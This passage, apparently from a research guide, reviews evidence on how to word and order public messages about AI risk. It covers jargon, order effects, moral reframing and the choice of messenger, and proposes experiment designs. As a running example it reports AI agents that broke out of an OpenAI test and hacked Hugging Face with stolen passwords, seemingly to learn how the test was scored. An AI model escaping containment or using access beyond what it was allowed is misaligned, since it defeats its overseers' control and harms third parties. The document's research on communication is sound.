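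Writers can try to counter the image of AI as a sentient being by defining the term. In a pilot study for FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), researchers asked 250 people what AI was, and a common answer was a sentient, autonomous being. Participants then read one of five definitions. The two most effective definitions described AI as a way of finding patterns in large amounts of data, and one of them added that AI is not conscious as humans are. Both reduced people's focus on sentience. However, the study had no comparison group that read no definition, so part of the change may have come from answering the same questions twice.

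This definition could also weaken a warning about loss of control, because a program that finds patterns doesn't sound capable of breaking out of a test. A better definition for such a warning might describe AI systems that carry out long tasks on computers without supervision, and add that these systems don't need feelings to do damage.

### Words that mark a camp

"Doomer" is a mocking name for someone who expects AI to destroy humanity, though some people use it about themselves. "P(doom)" is shorthand for a person's estimate of the probability of such a disaster. Readers who recognise these terms may associate the writer with a particular online crowd and respond to that crowd rather than to the message. The terms may also make readers who don't know them feel like outsiders. Field describes the online debate about existential risk as increasingly tribal.

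A politically loaded name can increase both support and opposition, as a 2013 poll on health care showed. Pollsters for the television channel CNBC asked half of their respondents about "Obamacare" and the other half about the "Affordable Care Act", two names for the same law. "Obamacare" drew more opposition (46% compared with 37%) and more support (29% compared with 22%), because far fewer people said they didn't know. People could tell from the president's name which side they were on. "Doomer" could work in the same way, attracting some readers and repelling others with little change in the average.

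Researchers have studied the effect of word choice most closely with "global warming" and "climate change". In 2011 Jonathon Schuldt and colleagues reported an experiment in which 60% of Republicans believed in "climate change" but only 44% believed in "global warming". The wording made almost no difference to Democrats, about 87% of whom believed in it under each name. However, the "global warming" question asked whether temperatures had been "going up", while the "climate change" question asked whether they had been "changing", and someone can consistently believe that temperatures change without believing that they are rising.

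Other experiments found smaller effects or none. Ana Villar and Jon Krosnick also asked Americans in 2011 how serious the problem was. Overall, people rated "climate change" and "global warming" equally serious, but Republicans rated "climate change" as more serious and Democrats rated "global warming" as more serious. A similar experiment in 31 European countries found no difference. In 2020 Alistair Soutter and René Mõttus tried to replicate the American result on belief, using participants in the United States, Britain and Australia, and found that wording had little or no effect.

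The populations and questions differed, so the effect may not have faded. Fading is plausible, though, because people associate a term with one political side only while that side uses it more than the other, and by 2020 most people had heard both climate terms for years. Words about AI may still be gaining or losing such associations, so a 2024 test could already be a poor guide to how "doomer" sounds to a Republican or a Democrat.

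### Words that sound like manipulation

In 1994 the marketing researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright argued that people learn to recognise persuasion tactics. Once they notice one, they think about what the persuader wants and may stop thinking about the claim. "Existential threat" is easy to suspect as a tactic because politicians and executives apply it to things like trade deals and rival streaming services. Readers who have often heard it used this way may take it as exaggeration even when the writer means it literally.

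Replacing "existential threat" with plainer words does not necessarily make a message gentler. "AI could kill everyone" is plainer than "AI is an existential threat" and probably more alarming. Readers may trust it more because its meaning is clear, or less because it sounds absurd. Existential risk ranked low in the message test by Trippenbach and colleagues, but this doesn't show how the wording affects readers, because the test compared whole themes rather than different wordings of the same claim.

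Climate campaigners and news organisations have also tried stronger words, such as "climate crisis" and "climate emergency". In an experiment published in 2021, Lauren Feldman and Sol Hart found that these terms did not make readers of news articles more engaged with climate change, and that "climate emergency" made the coverage seem slightly less credible. In 2024 Wändi Bruine de Bruin and colleagues reported that Americans were less familiar with "climate crisis" and "climate emergency" than with the older terms, and no more concerned about them.

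The same year, Danielle Goldwert and colleagues tested ten climate terms on 6,132 people in 63 countries and found no effect on willingness to take action. With about 600 people per term, the study could reliably detect a difference of about 0.16 SD between any two terms. A large effect is unlikely, at least for single words on a subject people know well. AI terms may matter more because many readers have less settled opinions about what the terms refer to.

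### Why two polls cannot isolate a word

At the end of September 2026, the communications firm Bryson Gillette asked 1,000 registered voters about "superintelligent AI", which it defined for them as AI that surpasses human intelligence in almost every area, such as science, strategy and persuading people. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% opposed companies building it and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it.

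Other polls used different words, so their results should be compared with this poll's with caution. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) presents a survey from a year earlier about "advanced AI". The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, gives some of the results. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports a September 2026 poll by Data for Progress about a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligent programs.

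| Pollster | Date | Sample | Question, in substance | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette | End of Sept 2026 | 1,000 registered voters | Should companies build superintelligent AI? | 58% opposed | Mousicos |
| Data for Progress | Sept 2026 | Over 1,300 likely voters | Do you support a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligent programs? | 68% in support | Common Dreams |
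| Bryson Gillette | 29 Sept–5 Oct 2025 | 2,000 adults | How likely is advanced AI to do significant harm to humanity without proper safeguards? | Two-thirds said likely | Future of Life Institute |

Someone might notice that opposition was ten points higher in the poll about the bill and conclude that adding "advanced AI" makes people more hostile than "superintelligent AI" alone. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since the margin of error for the difference between these two polls is about four points. But the gap between two polls has several parts:

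Gap = effect of the word + effect of the rest of the question + difference between the samples + change in opinion over time + chance

The polls report only the total. The Data for Progress question was about a bill that would also set up a regulator, while Bryson Gillette asked about companies. Likely voters also differ from registered voters, and there was a year of news about AI between the 2025 poll and the two in 2026.

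The rest of the question can change answers a great deal. In AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, support for banning a local data centre was 57% when the alternative was a data centre with no AI-specific rules, but 38% when the alternative had mandatory safeguards. *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, a newsletter article by Second Raven, gives another example from 2025. Americans were almost evenly split when Ipsos asked whether products and services that use AI had more benefits than drawbacks, but far more were concerned than excited when Pew asked about their feelings.

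Bryson Gillette could have isolated the effect of the term "superintelligent AI" by asking half its respondents about "superintelligent AI" and the other half about "advanced AI", with the same definition and question. With 500 people per half, the poll would reliably detect only differences of about nine percentage points or more. Detecting a three-point difference would take about 4,200 people per half. Including the definition would show whether the term still matters when everyone knows what it refers to. Without the definition, the poll would show how people respond to the term as they normally encounter it, but they might be imagining different machines.

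Randomised comparisons of "superintelligence", "AGI" and "advanced AI" in otherwise identical messages are hard to find, so advice to prefer one of them rests mostly on guesswork and polls like these. Other terms are difficult to compare fairly because they mean different things. "Slow", "pause" and "stop" are three different proposals, so people who support the first but not the third, as many Americans did in September 2026, are responding to the policies rather than the wording. "AI safety" covers accidents and loss of control, while "AI security" suggests hackers and hostile states. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025, it also narrowed the institute's focus, so a later change in public attitudes would not have shown that the new name caused it.

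### Testing a loaded paragraph against a plain one

Here is a short paragraph in loaded and technical language:

> High-p(doom) researchers have long warned that misaligned superintelligence is an existential threat. This summer, rogue agents escaped an OpenAI eval and attacked Hugging Face. Congress must rein in the labs by mandating third-party evals before deployment.

And here are the same facts and the same request in plain words:

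> Some researchers have long thought it likely that AI far more capable than people would pursue goals we never intended and wipe out humanity or ruin its future for good. This summer, AI agents broke out of a test at OpenAI and hacked another company, Hugging Face. Congress should require AI companies to have outside experts test their systems before release.

The match isn't perfect, because "rogue" suggests a motive and "AI agents" doesn't, and "must" is more forceful than "should". The plain version is also longer, because jargon is more concise, so a difference in reading time would be hard to interpret.

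Randomly assigning people to read the loaded or the plain paragraph would show whether the loaded language has an effect overall, but not which words cause it. Researchers could instead sort the words into four kinds: technical ("misaligned", "eval"), cinematic ("superintelligence", "rogue"), tribal ("p(doom)") and forceful ("existential threat", "must"). Using either the loaded or the plain form of each kind would give 16 (2⁴) versions of the paragraph, and each participant would read one.

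To find the effect of the technical words, researchers compare everyone who saw them with everyone who saw the plain alternatives. The other three kinds of words are balanced across the two groups, so each of the four comparisons uses the whole sample. About 3,140 people are enough to detect an effect of 0.1 SD for each kind, or about 4,500 with a Bonferroni correction for four tests. Four separate experiments without the correction would need more than 12,500 people. Researchers would still have to repeat the experiment with several different paragraphs to learn whether the results apply beyond this one.

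Average concern about AI would be a poor measure on its own, because a word can put off some readers while winning over others. The table gives a more direct measure of each problem.

| Why the reader is lost | What to measure | Result that would point to the problem |
|---|---|---|
| She doesn't understand | Her account of the paragraph in her own words | More errors after technical words |
| She thinks of a film | The thoughts she lists after reading | More mentions of films, and more remarks that the danger is unrealistic |
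| She sees a rival camp | Which group she thinks the writer belongs to, and her own politics | Opposite effects on readers with different politics |
| She suspects manipulation | Ratings of the writer's honesty and of pressure | Lower honesty and higher pressure after forceful words |

The test should also record how many people choose to read on when they are paid the same either way. If about half do, a sample of 3,140 is enough to reliably detect a difference of five percentage points between loaded and plain words. People should make this choice right after reading the paragraph, before any questions about films or manipulation suggest those ideas to them.

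In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), participants gave their views before and after reading a packet of articles that described AI systems in either human or non-human terms. A fifth group read articles about severe, large-scale risks, to check whether a single reading session could change people's views at all. This test could include a similar group, because if even a strong message has no effect, finding no difference between two wordings may only mean that the experiment was too insensitive to detect one.

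## What to say first: the order of a message

A writer who wants to mention job loss, the Hugging Face break-in, extinction and independent testing in one article has to decide which comes first. Some campaigners recommend starting with present-day harms, and *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* takes its title from this advice. But the studies behind the advice, including the message test by Trippenbach and colleagues, compared separate messages about different harms. A theme that does badly by itself could still do well in the third paragraph of an article about something else.

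An order effect is a difference in people's responses caused only by the order in which the same content is presented. Experiments that measure order effects for AI-risk messages are hard to find, so most of the evidence comes from research on other topics.

### Why order could matter

People tend to remember the first and last items on a list better than the ones in the middle. Psychologists call these advantages the primacy effect and the recency effect. With arguments, primacy could arise because readers are fresh at the start and interpret later points in light of what they have already accepted. Recency could arise because the last point is easiest to recall when someone asks for their opinion.

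An early claim can also affect how far readers trust the writer. *Proceed with Caution* (Whittaker, 2026) reports on a July poll of 1,000 registered US voters, who worried most about the immediate risks of technology to themselves and their families. A writer who opens with those risks starts from something many readers already believe, and may seem more sensible when the article turns to extinction. But readers may feel tricked if three paragraphs on job losses lead abruptly to a sentence about the end of humanity.

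An alarming opening may make people stop reading before they reach the rest. As a hypothetical example, suppose 1,000 people start an article, and 40% leave during an opening on extinction but only 20% during an opening on jobs. A call for independent testing at the end then reaches at most 600 people if extinction comes first and at most 800 if jobs come first. But all 1,000 see at least some of the extinction passage if it opens the article, and at most 800 see it if jobs come first. A writer who mainly wants people to read about extinction might accept the higher drop-out.

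Readers' emotions also change as they read. An article that describes a risk and then a remedy may leave them hopeful, while the same facts in the reverse order may leave them frightened.

### Evidence on first and last place

In 1925 the psychologist Frederick Lund gave students arguments for and against several propositions, and found that the side they read first influenced them more. He proposed a "law of primacy" in persuasion. Carl Hovland and Wallace Mandell repeated the work in the 1950s and found no consistent advantage for the first side.

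In 1959, Norman Miller and Donald Campbell cleared up some of the confusion about order by varying the timing. Students heard both sides of a lawsuit in one order or the other. When a week separated the two sides and students gave their opinion right after the second, the second had more influence. When the sides came back to back and students gave their opinion a week later, the first had more influence. A week's gap lets people forget the first side while they still remember the second well. If they hear both together and then wait, their memory of both fades, and any advantage the first side gained from going first can show in their opinions.

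The effect of order also depends on how much people care about the topic. In 1994 Curtis Haugtvedt and Duane Wegener reported that the first message had more influence on students who thought an issue affected them, and the last message had more influence on those who did not. Petty and colleagues later found that this pattern depends on whether the arguments come as two separate messages or run together.

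All these experiments tested opposing messages, as when a voter reads a warning about AI and then a company's reply. An article that moves from AI's effect on jobs to the risk of extinction argues only one side. Researchers in the 1940s and 1950s tested whether a one-sided message should start or end with its strongest argument, and found little difference.

Ballots give a rough idea of how large a pure order effect can be outside the laboratory. California decides the order of candidates' names by lottery. Daniel Ho and Kosuke Imai reported in 2008 that being listed first gained major-party candidates one to three percentage points in primaries, but had no clear effect for them in general elections, when voters could choose by party. But picking a name from a list is very different from following an argument.

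Order can matter much more when the first item changes the standard by which people judge the second. In a 1948 survey, 37% of Americans said the United States should admit communist reporters, but 73% said so when interviewers first asked whether the Soviet Union should admit American reporters. The first Many Labs project found the same kind of effect in 2014. The question about American reporters made people think about equal treatment. Opening with job loss would not change how people judge extinction risk in a similar way, but opening with the Hugging Face break-in might, because readers who accept that AI agents have already escaped from a test can't so easily call loss of control impossible.

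The best classic evidence for starting with points of agreement is an experiment William McGuire published in 1957. Students received a series of messages from one source, some with welcome conclusions and some with unwelcome ones. They accepted more overall when the welcome messages came first, perhaps because people who get unwelcome messages first learn to stop paying attention. The parallel with AI messages is loose, because readers agree with claims about job loss but hardly welcome them.

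### Threat first, then hope

In *Emotional Flow in Persuasive Health Messages*, Nabi (2015) argued that researchers should study how people's emotions develop over a message instead of looking for the one emotion that persuades best. She called this development emotional flow. The sequence health researchers have studied most is a threat followed by a hopeful remedy. Frightened people have a reason to want the remedy, and feeling hopeful gives them a reason to act on it.

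In an experiment described in *Hope in the Depths of Despair*, participants read about HPV, a sexually transmitted virus, and then about how well vaccination works. Confidence in the vaccine raised hope more among people who saw HPV as a greater threat, and the more hopeful people were, the more they intended to protect themselves. But everyone read about the threat first, so the experiment can't show that this order is better than the reverse.

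Peinado and Nabi (2024), in *Emotional shifts in health messages as a strategy for generating talk*, compared messages that moved from negative to positive emotions with messages that stayed frightening. According to the literature review in *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions*, people who read the shifting messages felt more able to protect themselves, had stronger intentions to do so and talked about the message more. The shifting messages also contained hopeful material that the others lacked, so that material may have helped regardless of its position. Roniger's mixed article about AI, which moved from fear to hope, has the same limitation because she never tested the reverse order.

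Two vaccine experiments published in 2026 were less encouraging. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* reports an experiment in which 440 students saw only facts, facts followed by a threat, or facts followed by a threat and then hope. The three groups did not differ significantly in their emotions, and unvaccinated students were no more likely to plan a vaccination after one version than after another. With roughly 147 people per group, the study could reliably detect a difference in emotions of about 0.33 SD or more. The unvaccinated students were a smaller group, so a difference in their intentions would have to be larger to be detected reliably, and a modest benefit is possible.

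Lee, Martinez and Bolls (2026), in *Emotional Flow in Vaccine Communication*, recorded the heart rate, sweating and frowning of 86 students as they watched videos about COVID-19 vaccination. Videos with an emotional shift produced stronger physical signs of engagement than videos that were positive throughout, but left students more sceptical and less favourable towards their university's vaccination policy. Only the shifting videos contained negative material, so that material, rather than the shift, could explain the scepticism. Even so, the study shows that a message can hold people's attention and leave them less persuaded.

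Lee and colleagues also identify problems in earlier work. In one experiment, the versions with and without an emotional shift differed in length, so people who seemed more absorbed may have just seen more of the message. In another, a video about the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine that moved from fear to hope made people more willing to campaign for measures such as mandatory vaccination, but only if they already considered the issue highly relevant. An AI warning with the same structure might work mainly on people who already follow the subject.

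Researchers did reverse the sequence in some much older experiments, with conflicting results. Arthur Cohen reported in 1957 that an explanation of a grading system persuaded students more when it came after, rather than before, a passage that made them anxious about grades. In 1966 Howard Leventhal and Robert Singer published a test in which visitors to a New York state fair received dental advice before, after or in the middle of frightening material. The position of the advice made no clear difference to whether people accepted it. There is therefore much better evidence for including a remedy than for putting it in any particular place.

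### The Engagious dial tests

Engagious tested a complete sequence on AI risk with groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. The first round was on 28 and 29 July 2026 and the second on 13 and 20 August. Engagious has held its dial sessions online since 2020, so people from different regions can join the same group.

The firm expected a message to work best if it began with concerns people already had, used the credibility this earned to introduce catastrophic risks, and then turned to regulation. The version it recommends has four steps:

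1. Present-day harms, which are lost jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and loss of privacy.
2. An emerging problem, the attack on Hugging Face.
3. Future catastrophe, in which people use AI to cause disaster or gain control over others, or AI itself threatens humanity.
4. Specific policies.

The six policies would have the Department of Energy test AI systems for risks, and would require companies to report worrying incidents and have a "kill switch" for use in a crisis. They would also tighten US export controls on AI chips, let states pass safety laws if Congress did nothing, and give citizens more say over data centres.

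In the first round, participants supported these policies whether or not they worried about future catastrophe. A campaigner who only wants these six measures might therefore be able to leave out the third of the four steps, which is also the hardest to make believable.

Engagious first tried to make catastrophe believable by citing warnings from the company heads Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, the firm replaced the warnings with the story of Hugging Face.

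### The Hugging Face attack as an example

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a sealed test environment. *AI Briefing* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Faegre Drinker, reports that the models found previously unknown software flaws and used them with stolen passwords to hack into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Three investigators for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, then spent six days at OpenAI reviewing about 1,300 transcripts. METR reported on 26 August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

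Early accounts described the models as looking for the answers to a security test. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) adds that OpenAI never ran the check they were investigating. The last dial session was six days before METR published, so the script could not have included this correction. Anyone who uses the story now should correct the motive or leave it out, because an audience that catches one wrong detail may doubt the rest.

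Most participants had not heard of the attack, and many were horrified. Engagious reports "a sizable persuasive effect" and writes that people no longer dismissed future risks as implausible fearmongering. This fits what Jain and Kobe Yank-Jacobs argued in a conversation for The Argument, that voters would treat the dangers of AI as theoretical until they saw the effects in their own lives, but that opinion could then move quickly. People can also look up a past event, whereas they have to take an executive's prediction on trust.

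The story reminded participants of *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator*, *Star Trek* and other science fiction. Engagious had partly prompted the comparison by admitting in the new script that AI risk sounds like something from Hollywood. The comparison doesn't seem to have stopped people from taking the danger seriously, and mentioning it first may have removed an easy reason to dismiss the message.

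*Better AI Starts With Better Framing of AI*, an article in The Contrarian by a member of the FrameWorks Institute, argues against such comparisons. It criticises policymakers who spoke of the Hugging Face agents as if they were characters in *Terminator 2*. On this view, people who imagine villains look for ways to keep them out or punish them, when they should be looking at the companies that built the system. People who think AI is unstoppable may also see no point in regulating it. Engagious's dial tests do not settle what remedies people would have thought of themselves, because they mostly examined whether participants believed the danger, and the script supplied the policies. A writer could keep attention on the company by mentioning that, according to MINT Research, monitoring software would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in but wasn't running during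 the test.

### Whether the order made the difference

Engagious tested no other order, such as opening with the Hugging Face attack or describing catastrophe before jobs. The plan to move from present harms to catastrophe to regulation predates the first round, in which catastrophe failed to convince conservatives. If the first script followed that plan, the order was not enough by itself, and the improvement in August must have come from something else.

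Several things changed between the rounds.

| Part of the script | Round 1 (July) | Round 2 (August) |
|---|---|---|
| Reason to believe in catastrophic risk | Warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei | The Hugging Face attack |
| Claim about AI's effect on people | "AI is making people dumber" | "AI is dehumanizing" |
| Likeness to science fiction | Not acknowledged | Acknowledged |
| Response to catastrophic risk | Liberals fairly convinced, conservatives not | More plausible to participants |

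The Hugging Face story is the most likely cause of the change, since it bears directly on whether AI can escape control and participants reacted to it strongly. The other changes could also have contributed, and so could the news. Faegre Drinker reports that Anthropic revealed hacking by its own models during security tests a few days after OpenAI's disclosure.

The new claim about dehumanisation did much better than the one it replaced, especially with liberals. People who used AI did not think it was making them dumber, although they worried about its effects on children's education. The old wording may have sounded like criticism of the listener, while "dehumanizing" describes something that happens to everyone. The two phrases also make different claims, so they differ in emphasis as well as wording.

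Conservatives grudgingly accepted regulation after hearing about present and future dangers. In both rounds they preferred specific measures to "more regulation", because they distrusted bureaucracy. Liberals liked the specific measures too, but some thought companies would ignore them or the government would enforce them badly. Some conservative men worried that American rules would not restrain China, and most of these men favoured a binding international agreement. A writer addressing them may need to add such an agreement to the last step.

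Engagious published only a short summary, without the number of people in each group or their dial scores. If each round had 40 people (an invented figure), a comparison between the rounds could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.63 SD or more. The firm also tested a "techno-optimistic" script, with claims about longer lives, plentiful food and AI as an endlessly patient tutor. Participants found much of it hard to believe. Engagious called many of the script's arguments weak, so we can infer little from this test about how the sequence would fare against a good opponent. The summary also omits the order in which people heard the two scripts, which could have affected their reactions.

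Engagious does not name a client for the AI tests, although it names the research company Sago and the broadcaster NPR as partners in its *Swing Voter Project*. Companies and political campaigners pay the firm to improve their messages, and it called the techno-optimistic case the "opposition script", so whoever paid for the tests probably wanted more regulation. The findings could still be right, but the missing scores are more of a problem because readers can't check a favourable summary against them.

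### An experiment that would isolate order

A test of order needs five groups, with people assigned at random. One reads an unrelated text, one reads only about present-day harms, and one reads only about catastrophe. The other two read both passages, in opposite orders. The order effect is the difference between those last two groups:

Order effect = (mean for present harms, then catastrophe) − (mean for catastrophe, then present harms)

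In the table, 1,600 people in each group rate how plausible an AI catastrophe is on a seven-point scale, with a standard deviation of 1.5. All the numbers are invented.

| Group | Average plausibility (invented) |
|---|---|
| Unrelated text | 3.80 |
| Present harms only | 3.90 |
| Catastrophe only | 4.15 |
| Present harms, then catastrophe | 4.35 |
| Catastrophe, then present harms | 4.20 |

The order effect is 4.35 − 4.20, or 0.15 points, which is 0.1 SD. Its standard error is 1.5 × √(2/1,600), or about 0.053 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.25. In this example, opening with present harms helps a little.

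Putting present harms first adds 0.15 points over the reverse order. A campaigner who tested the recommended order only against the unrelated text would find an effect of 0.55 points and might credit the order with all of it, although the reverse order has an effect of 0.40 points. Comparing the recommended order with the catastrophe passage alone would also overstate the effect of order, because 0.05 points of that 0.20-point difference come from adding present harms at all (4.20 − 4.15).

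The two combined versions must contain the same sentences. A phrase such as "but there is worse to come" makes sense only in one order, so researchers should write passages that work in either position. The policies should come last in both versions, or the experiment would also vary how soon people learn about a remedy. Researchers could write each combined version in two forms, one with the attack and one with the executives' warnings, to find out whether the Hugging Face story matters more than the order. They need several passages of each kind, as with themes.

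If everyone has to read to the end, the experiment can't detect how early alarm affects quitting. Researchers could run a second version in which people may stop at any point and still receive full payment. They would have to ask everyone's opinion, including those who stopped. The result would combine any loss of readers with any change in persuasion. Comparing it with the compulsory version would give a rough idea of how much of the order effect came from quitting.

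The best order may also differ between conservatives and liberals. If each group were half conservative and half liberal, the study could reliably detect a difference between their order effects only if it were at least about 0.2 SD, twice the order effect in the example. Detecting a difference of 0.1 SD would take about four times as many people. A follow-up a week later would be cheaper, and it seems essential given Miller and Campbell's results, because an advantage for the last passage could disappear as people forget that passage.

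## Reframing for sceptical and hostile readers

A reader who thinks AI can only do what its makers tell it to will probably object to a warning about losing control, wherever the warning appears in an article. Reframing means restating a claim in other terms, values or examples so that a resistant reader will consider it. People reject warnings about AI for quite different reasons, so a writer has to know what the reader objects to before choosing a restatement.

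### What sceptics object to

In 2023 the research group Rethink Priorities asked 1,101 American adults about the statement on extinction that AI scientists and company heads had signed that May. For the 342 people (31%) who disagreed with it, the group sorted their explanations by theme, and one explanation could contain several themes.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
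| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 22% |
| Humans will keep AI under control | 9% |
| AI has benefits | 9% |
| AI is not capable of causing harm | 5% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 3% |

More than a third said that other problems matter more. The statement may have encouraged this response by putting AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, a comparison that many people specifically disputed. Someone can think nuclear war is the greater danger and still want independent tests of AI systems. A writer can avoid the argument by asking for the tests without ranking AI against anything else.

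Many people also named climate change, which the statement leaves out. Participants under 30, the median age, were more likely than older ones to say other problems matter more (43% compared with 28%), though this finding was exploratory and the researchers wanted a larger study to confirm it. Adding climate change might have won over some of these people and put off others who think climate change is exaggerated.

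People who said AI was not a threat yet often treated that as a complete answer. They may have assumed there would be time to react later. A writer could address that assumption by explaining how long it takes to pass a law and set up a testing body, which a more vivid description of extinction would not do.

Only about ten people dismissed the risk as science fiction, fewer than campaigners who worry about sounding like a film plot might expect. But people don't always know why they hold an opinion, and someone who hears a good answer to one objection may find another. The survey also predates the hacking incidents of 2026, which may have weakened the "not yet" objection.

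The list omits distrust of the speaker and dislike of regulation, probably because the statement names no speaker and proposes no law, but both matter in practice. Most Americans in the Quinnipiac poll had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and conservatives in the Engagious groups distrusted bureaucracy.

Each objection needs its own reply. Further evidence that AI agents can escape control might persuade someone who doubts the risk, but it would do little for someone who believes in the risk and expects a new federal agency to make everything worse. That reader might accept a narrower policy. Someone who thinks Sam Altman warns about AI to advertise his products might accept the same facts from a person with nothing to sell.

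### Moral reframing

According to moral foundations theory, developed by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues, liberals judge right and wrong mainly by care and fairness, while conservatives also give a lot of weight to loyalty, authority and purity. An argument based on fairness may therefore fail to persuade conservatives even if the policy would suit them. Moral reframing means defending the same policy with the audience's values.

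Feinberg and Willer (2015), in *From Gulf to Bridge*, made arguing from the other side's values the best-known tactic for reaching political opponents. When they asked people to write an argument that would convince the other side, fewer than one in ten used that side's values. Feinberg and Willer think advocates' own moral convictions make them less able and less willing to argue this way.

The six studies in *From Gulf to Bridge* also tested reframed arguments. Conservatives read an argument for same-sex marriage based on either fairness or patriotism. The patriotic version, which described same-sex couples as "proud and patriotic Americans" who contribute to the economy, persuaded them significantly more, according to Stanford News (2015). Feinberg and Willer found similar results when they presented conservatives with arguments for national health insurance, and liberals with arguments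 for high military spending and for making English the official language.

A writer who wants conservatives to support independent testing could try the same approach:

> Parents should decide who gets to influence their children. No company should put a powerful new AI system into American homes until someone outside the company has tested it.

In a version for liberals, the case for the same law might be that the people with the least influence over AI will suffer most if it goes wrong.

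Later evidence on moral reframing is mixed. In 2016 Christopher Wolsko and colleagues reported that conservatives became more favourable to environmental protection after reading an appeal to patriotism, authority and purity. *The limits of moral framing in promoting pro-environmentalism* (Voit, Twardawski and Fischer, 2026) reports a preregistered replication of that work, and its title suggests a more cautious conclusion.

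Moral reframing also did poorly in a much larger test. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults, in which AI models discussed 707 political issues. The researchers randomly gave the model one of eight instructions, such as to tell stories, to use moral reframing or just to be as persuasive as it could. The model was significantly less persuasive when told to use moral reframing than when just told to be persuasive. The models may have been bad at choosing values that suited each person, though, so a skilled human writer might do better.

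Castelo and Ward (2021), in *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, tested value-based appeals intended to make conservatives more favourable to AI. They had first found that socially conservative Americans saw more risk than others in using AI to diagnose diseases and drive cars. They then gave 400 Americans one of two arguments for using AI in health care. The first, an appeal to purity, was that it would reduce the number of diseased and infected people. The second was that it would make good care available more equally.

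Conservatives' average support was 6.76 after the purity argument and 6.51 after the fairness argument, which was not a significant difference. Only about 54 conservatives were in this comparison, so it could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.76 SD or more. Liberals' support was clearly lower after the purity argument (7.07) than after the fairness argument (7.90), so an article written to suit conservatives may do worse with any liberals who read it. No group read a neutral text, however, so it is unclear whether the purity argument lowered liberals' support or the fairness argument raised it.

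Castelo and Ward ran another test on 188 conservatives, using a stronger text that appealed to purity, tradition and patriotic duty. Support was 6.23 after this text and 6.26 after one based on fairness and care. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is about −0.3 to 0.3 SD, which rules out a large advantage but not the effects of 0.1 or 0.2 SD that are common in persuasion research.

These results don't carry over directly to warnings. Castelo and Ward argued against what conservatives already thought about AI, whereas a writer warning conservatives in 2021 would have been agreeing with them. Conservatives may also have been rejecting the technology companies rather than the argument. Castelo and Ward suggest that the appeals might have worked better from a trusted conservative than from university researchers.

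### Answering objections inside the message

Sceptical readers will think of their main objection whether or not the writer mentions it. If the writer leaves it out, they may decide that the writer hasn't heard of it or is hiding it. In a two-sided message, the writer raises the opposing argument and either answers it or acknowledges it and moves on.

In 1999 Daniel O'Keefe pooled more than 100 comparisons of one-sided and two-sided messages. Messages that raised an objection and answered it were slightly more persuasive than one-sided ones, with a correlation of about .08, or roughly 0.16 SD. Those that left the objection unanswered were slightly less persuasive than one-sided ones, by about 0.1 SD. O'Keefe and Hoeken later reviewed message design choices and found that differences this small are typical.

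Here is a version for readers who believe that AI only follows orders:

> AI can do things its makers didn't tell it to do. When OpenAI gave its agents a security test, they broke out of it and hacked another company.

A weaker version would open with the claim that AI usually does what its makers want, and then turn to the need for testing. This gives readers a reason to disagree without rebutting it, though it might seem fair-minded.

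Research on American soldiers during the Second World War led to the rule that two-sided messages work better for opponents and one-sided messages for supporters. O'Keefe found little sign that the audience's initial opinion affects which type works better. A writer can therefore answer objections in an article for a mixed audience without much fear of losing the people who already agree.

It still matters which objection an article answers. Only 9% of those who disagreed with the 2023 statement said that humans would keep AI under control, so an article that opens with three paragraphs on this point answers an objection most of them did not raise. It would make more sense to start with competing priorities. For instance, the article could explain that companies could pay for the tests of their own systems, so a testing law need not take money from hospitals or climate policy.

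Experiments that isolate this tactic in messages about AI risk are hard to find. Engagious did something similar in its August script by admitting that the danger sounds like a film, but it changed other parts of the script at the same time.

### Changing the messenger

People can reject an argument because of who is making it. In 1966 Elaine Walster and colleagues reported that a convicted criminal was persuasive when he argued for stronger courts but not when he argued for weaker ones, a position readers could easily attribute to self-interest. For the same reason, climate campaigners have looked for conservative speakers. In an experiment published in 2018, Salil Benegal and Lyle Scruggs found that corrections of climate misinformation worked best when they came from Republican politicians.

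The head of an AI company can gain credibility by warning about AI against his own interest, but only if the audience agrees that the warning goes against his interest. Someone who thinks such warnings make the product look powerful, or keep out smaller competitors, will believe he is serving himself. Conservatives in the Engagious groups were unmoved by warnings from AI company heads, though a real incident made the danger more plausible to participants.

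Walsh (2025), in *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, describes experiments by Louise Lu, Zakary Tormala and Adam Duhachek in which participants read a message against their own view on a policy, such as a case against vaccination for people who favour vaccines. The researchers changed only the supposed source, telling some participants that people had written the arguments and others that AI had. In the first two experiments, participants who thought the message came from AI were more open to it. In the third they were more willing to share the arguments and look for more information, and in the fourth they felt less hostile to the other side.

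Participants thought AI was better informed than a person, less biased and less intent on changing their minds. People may not see it that way when the subject is AI itself. A chatbot's warning about AI might seem unusually candid, or it might seem like a publicity stunt by the company that built the chatbot. Walsh's results also concern openness, sharing and hostility, which matter for keeping someone reading but are not the same as a change of opinion.

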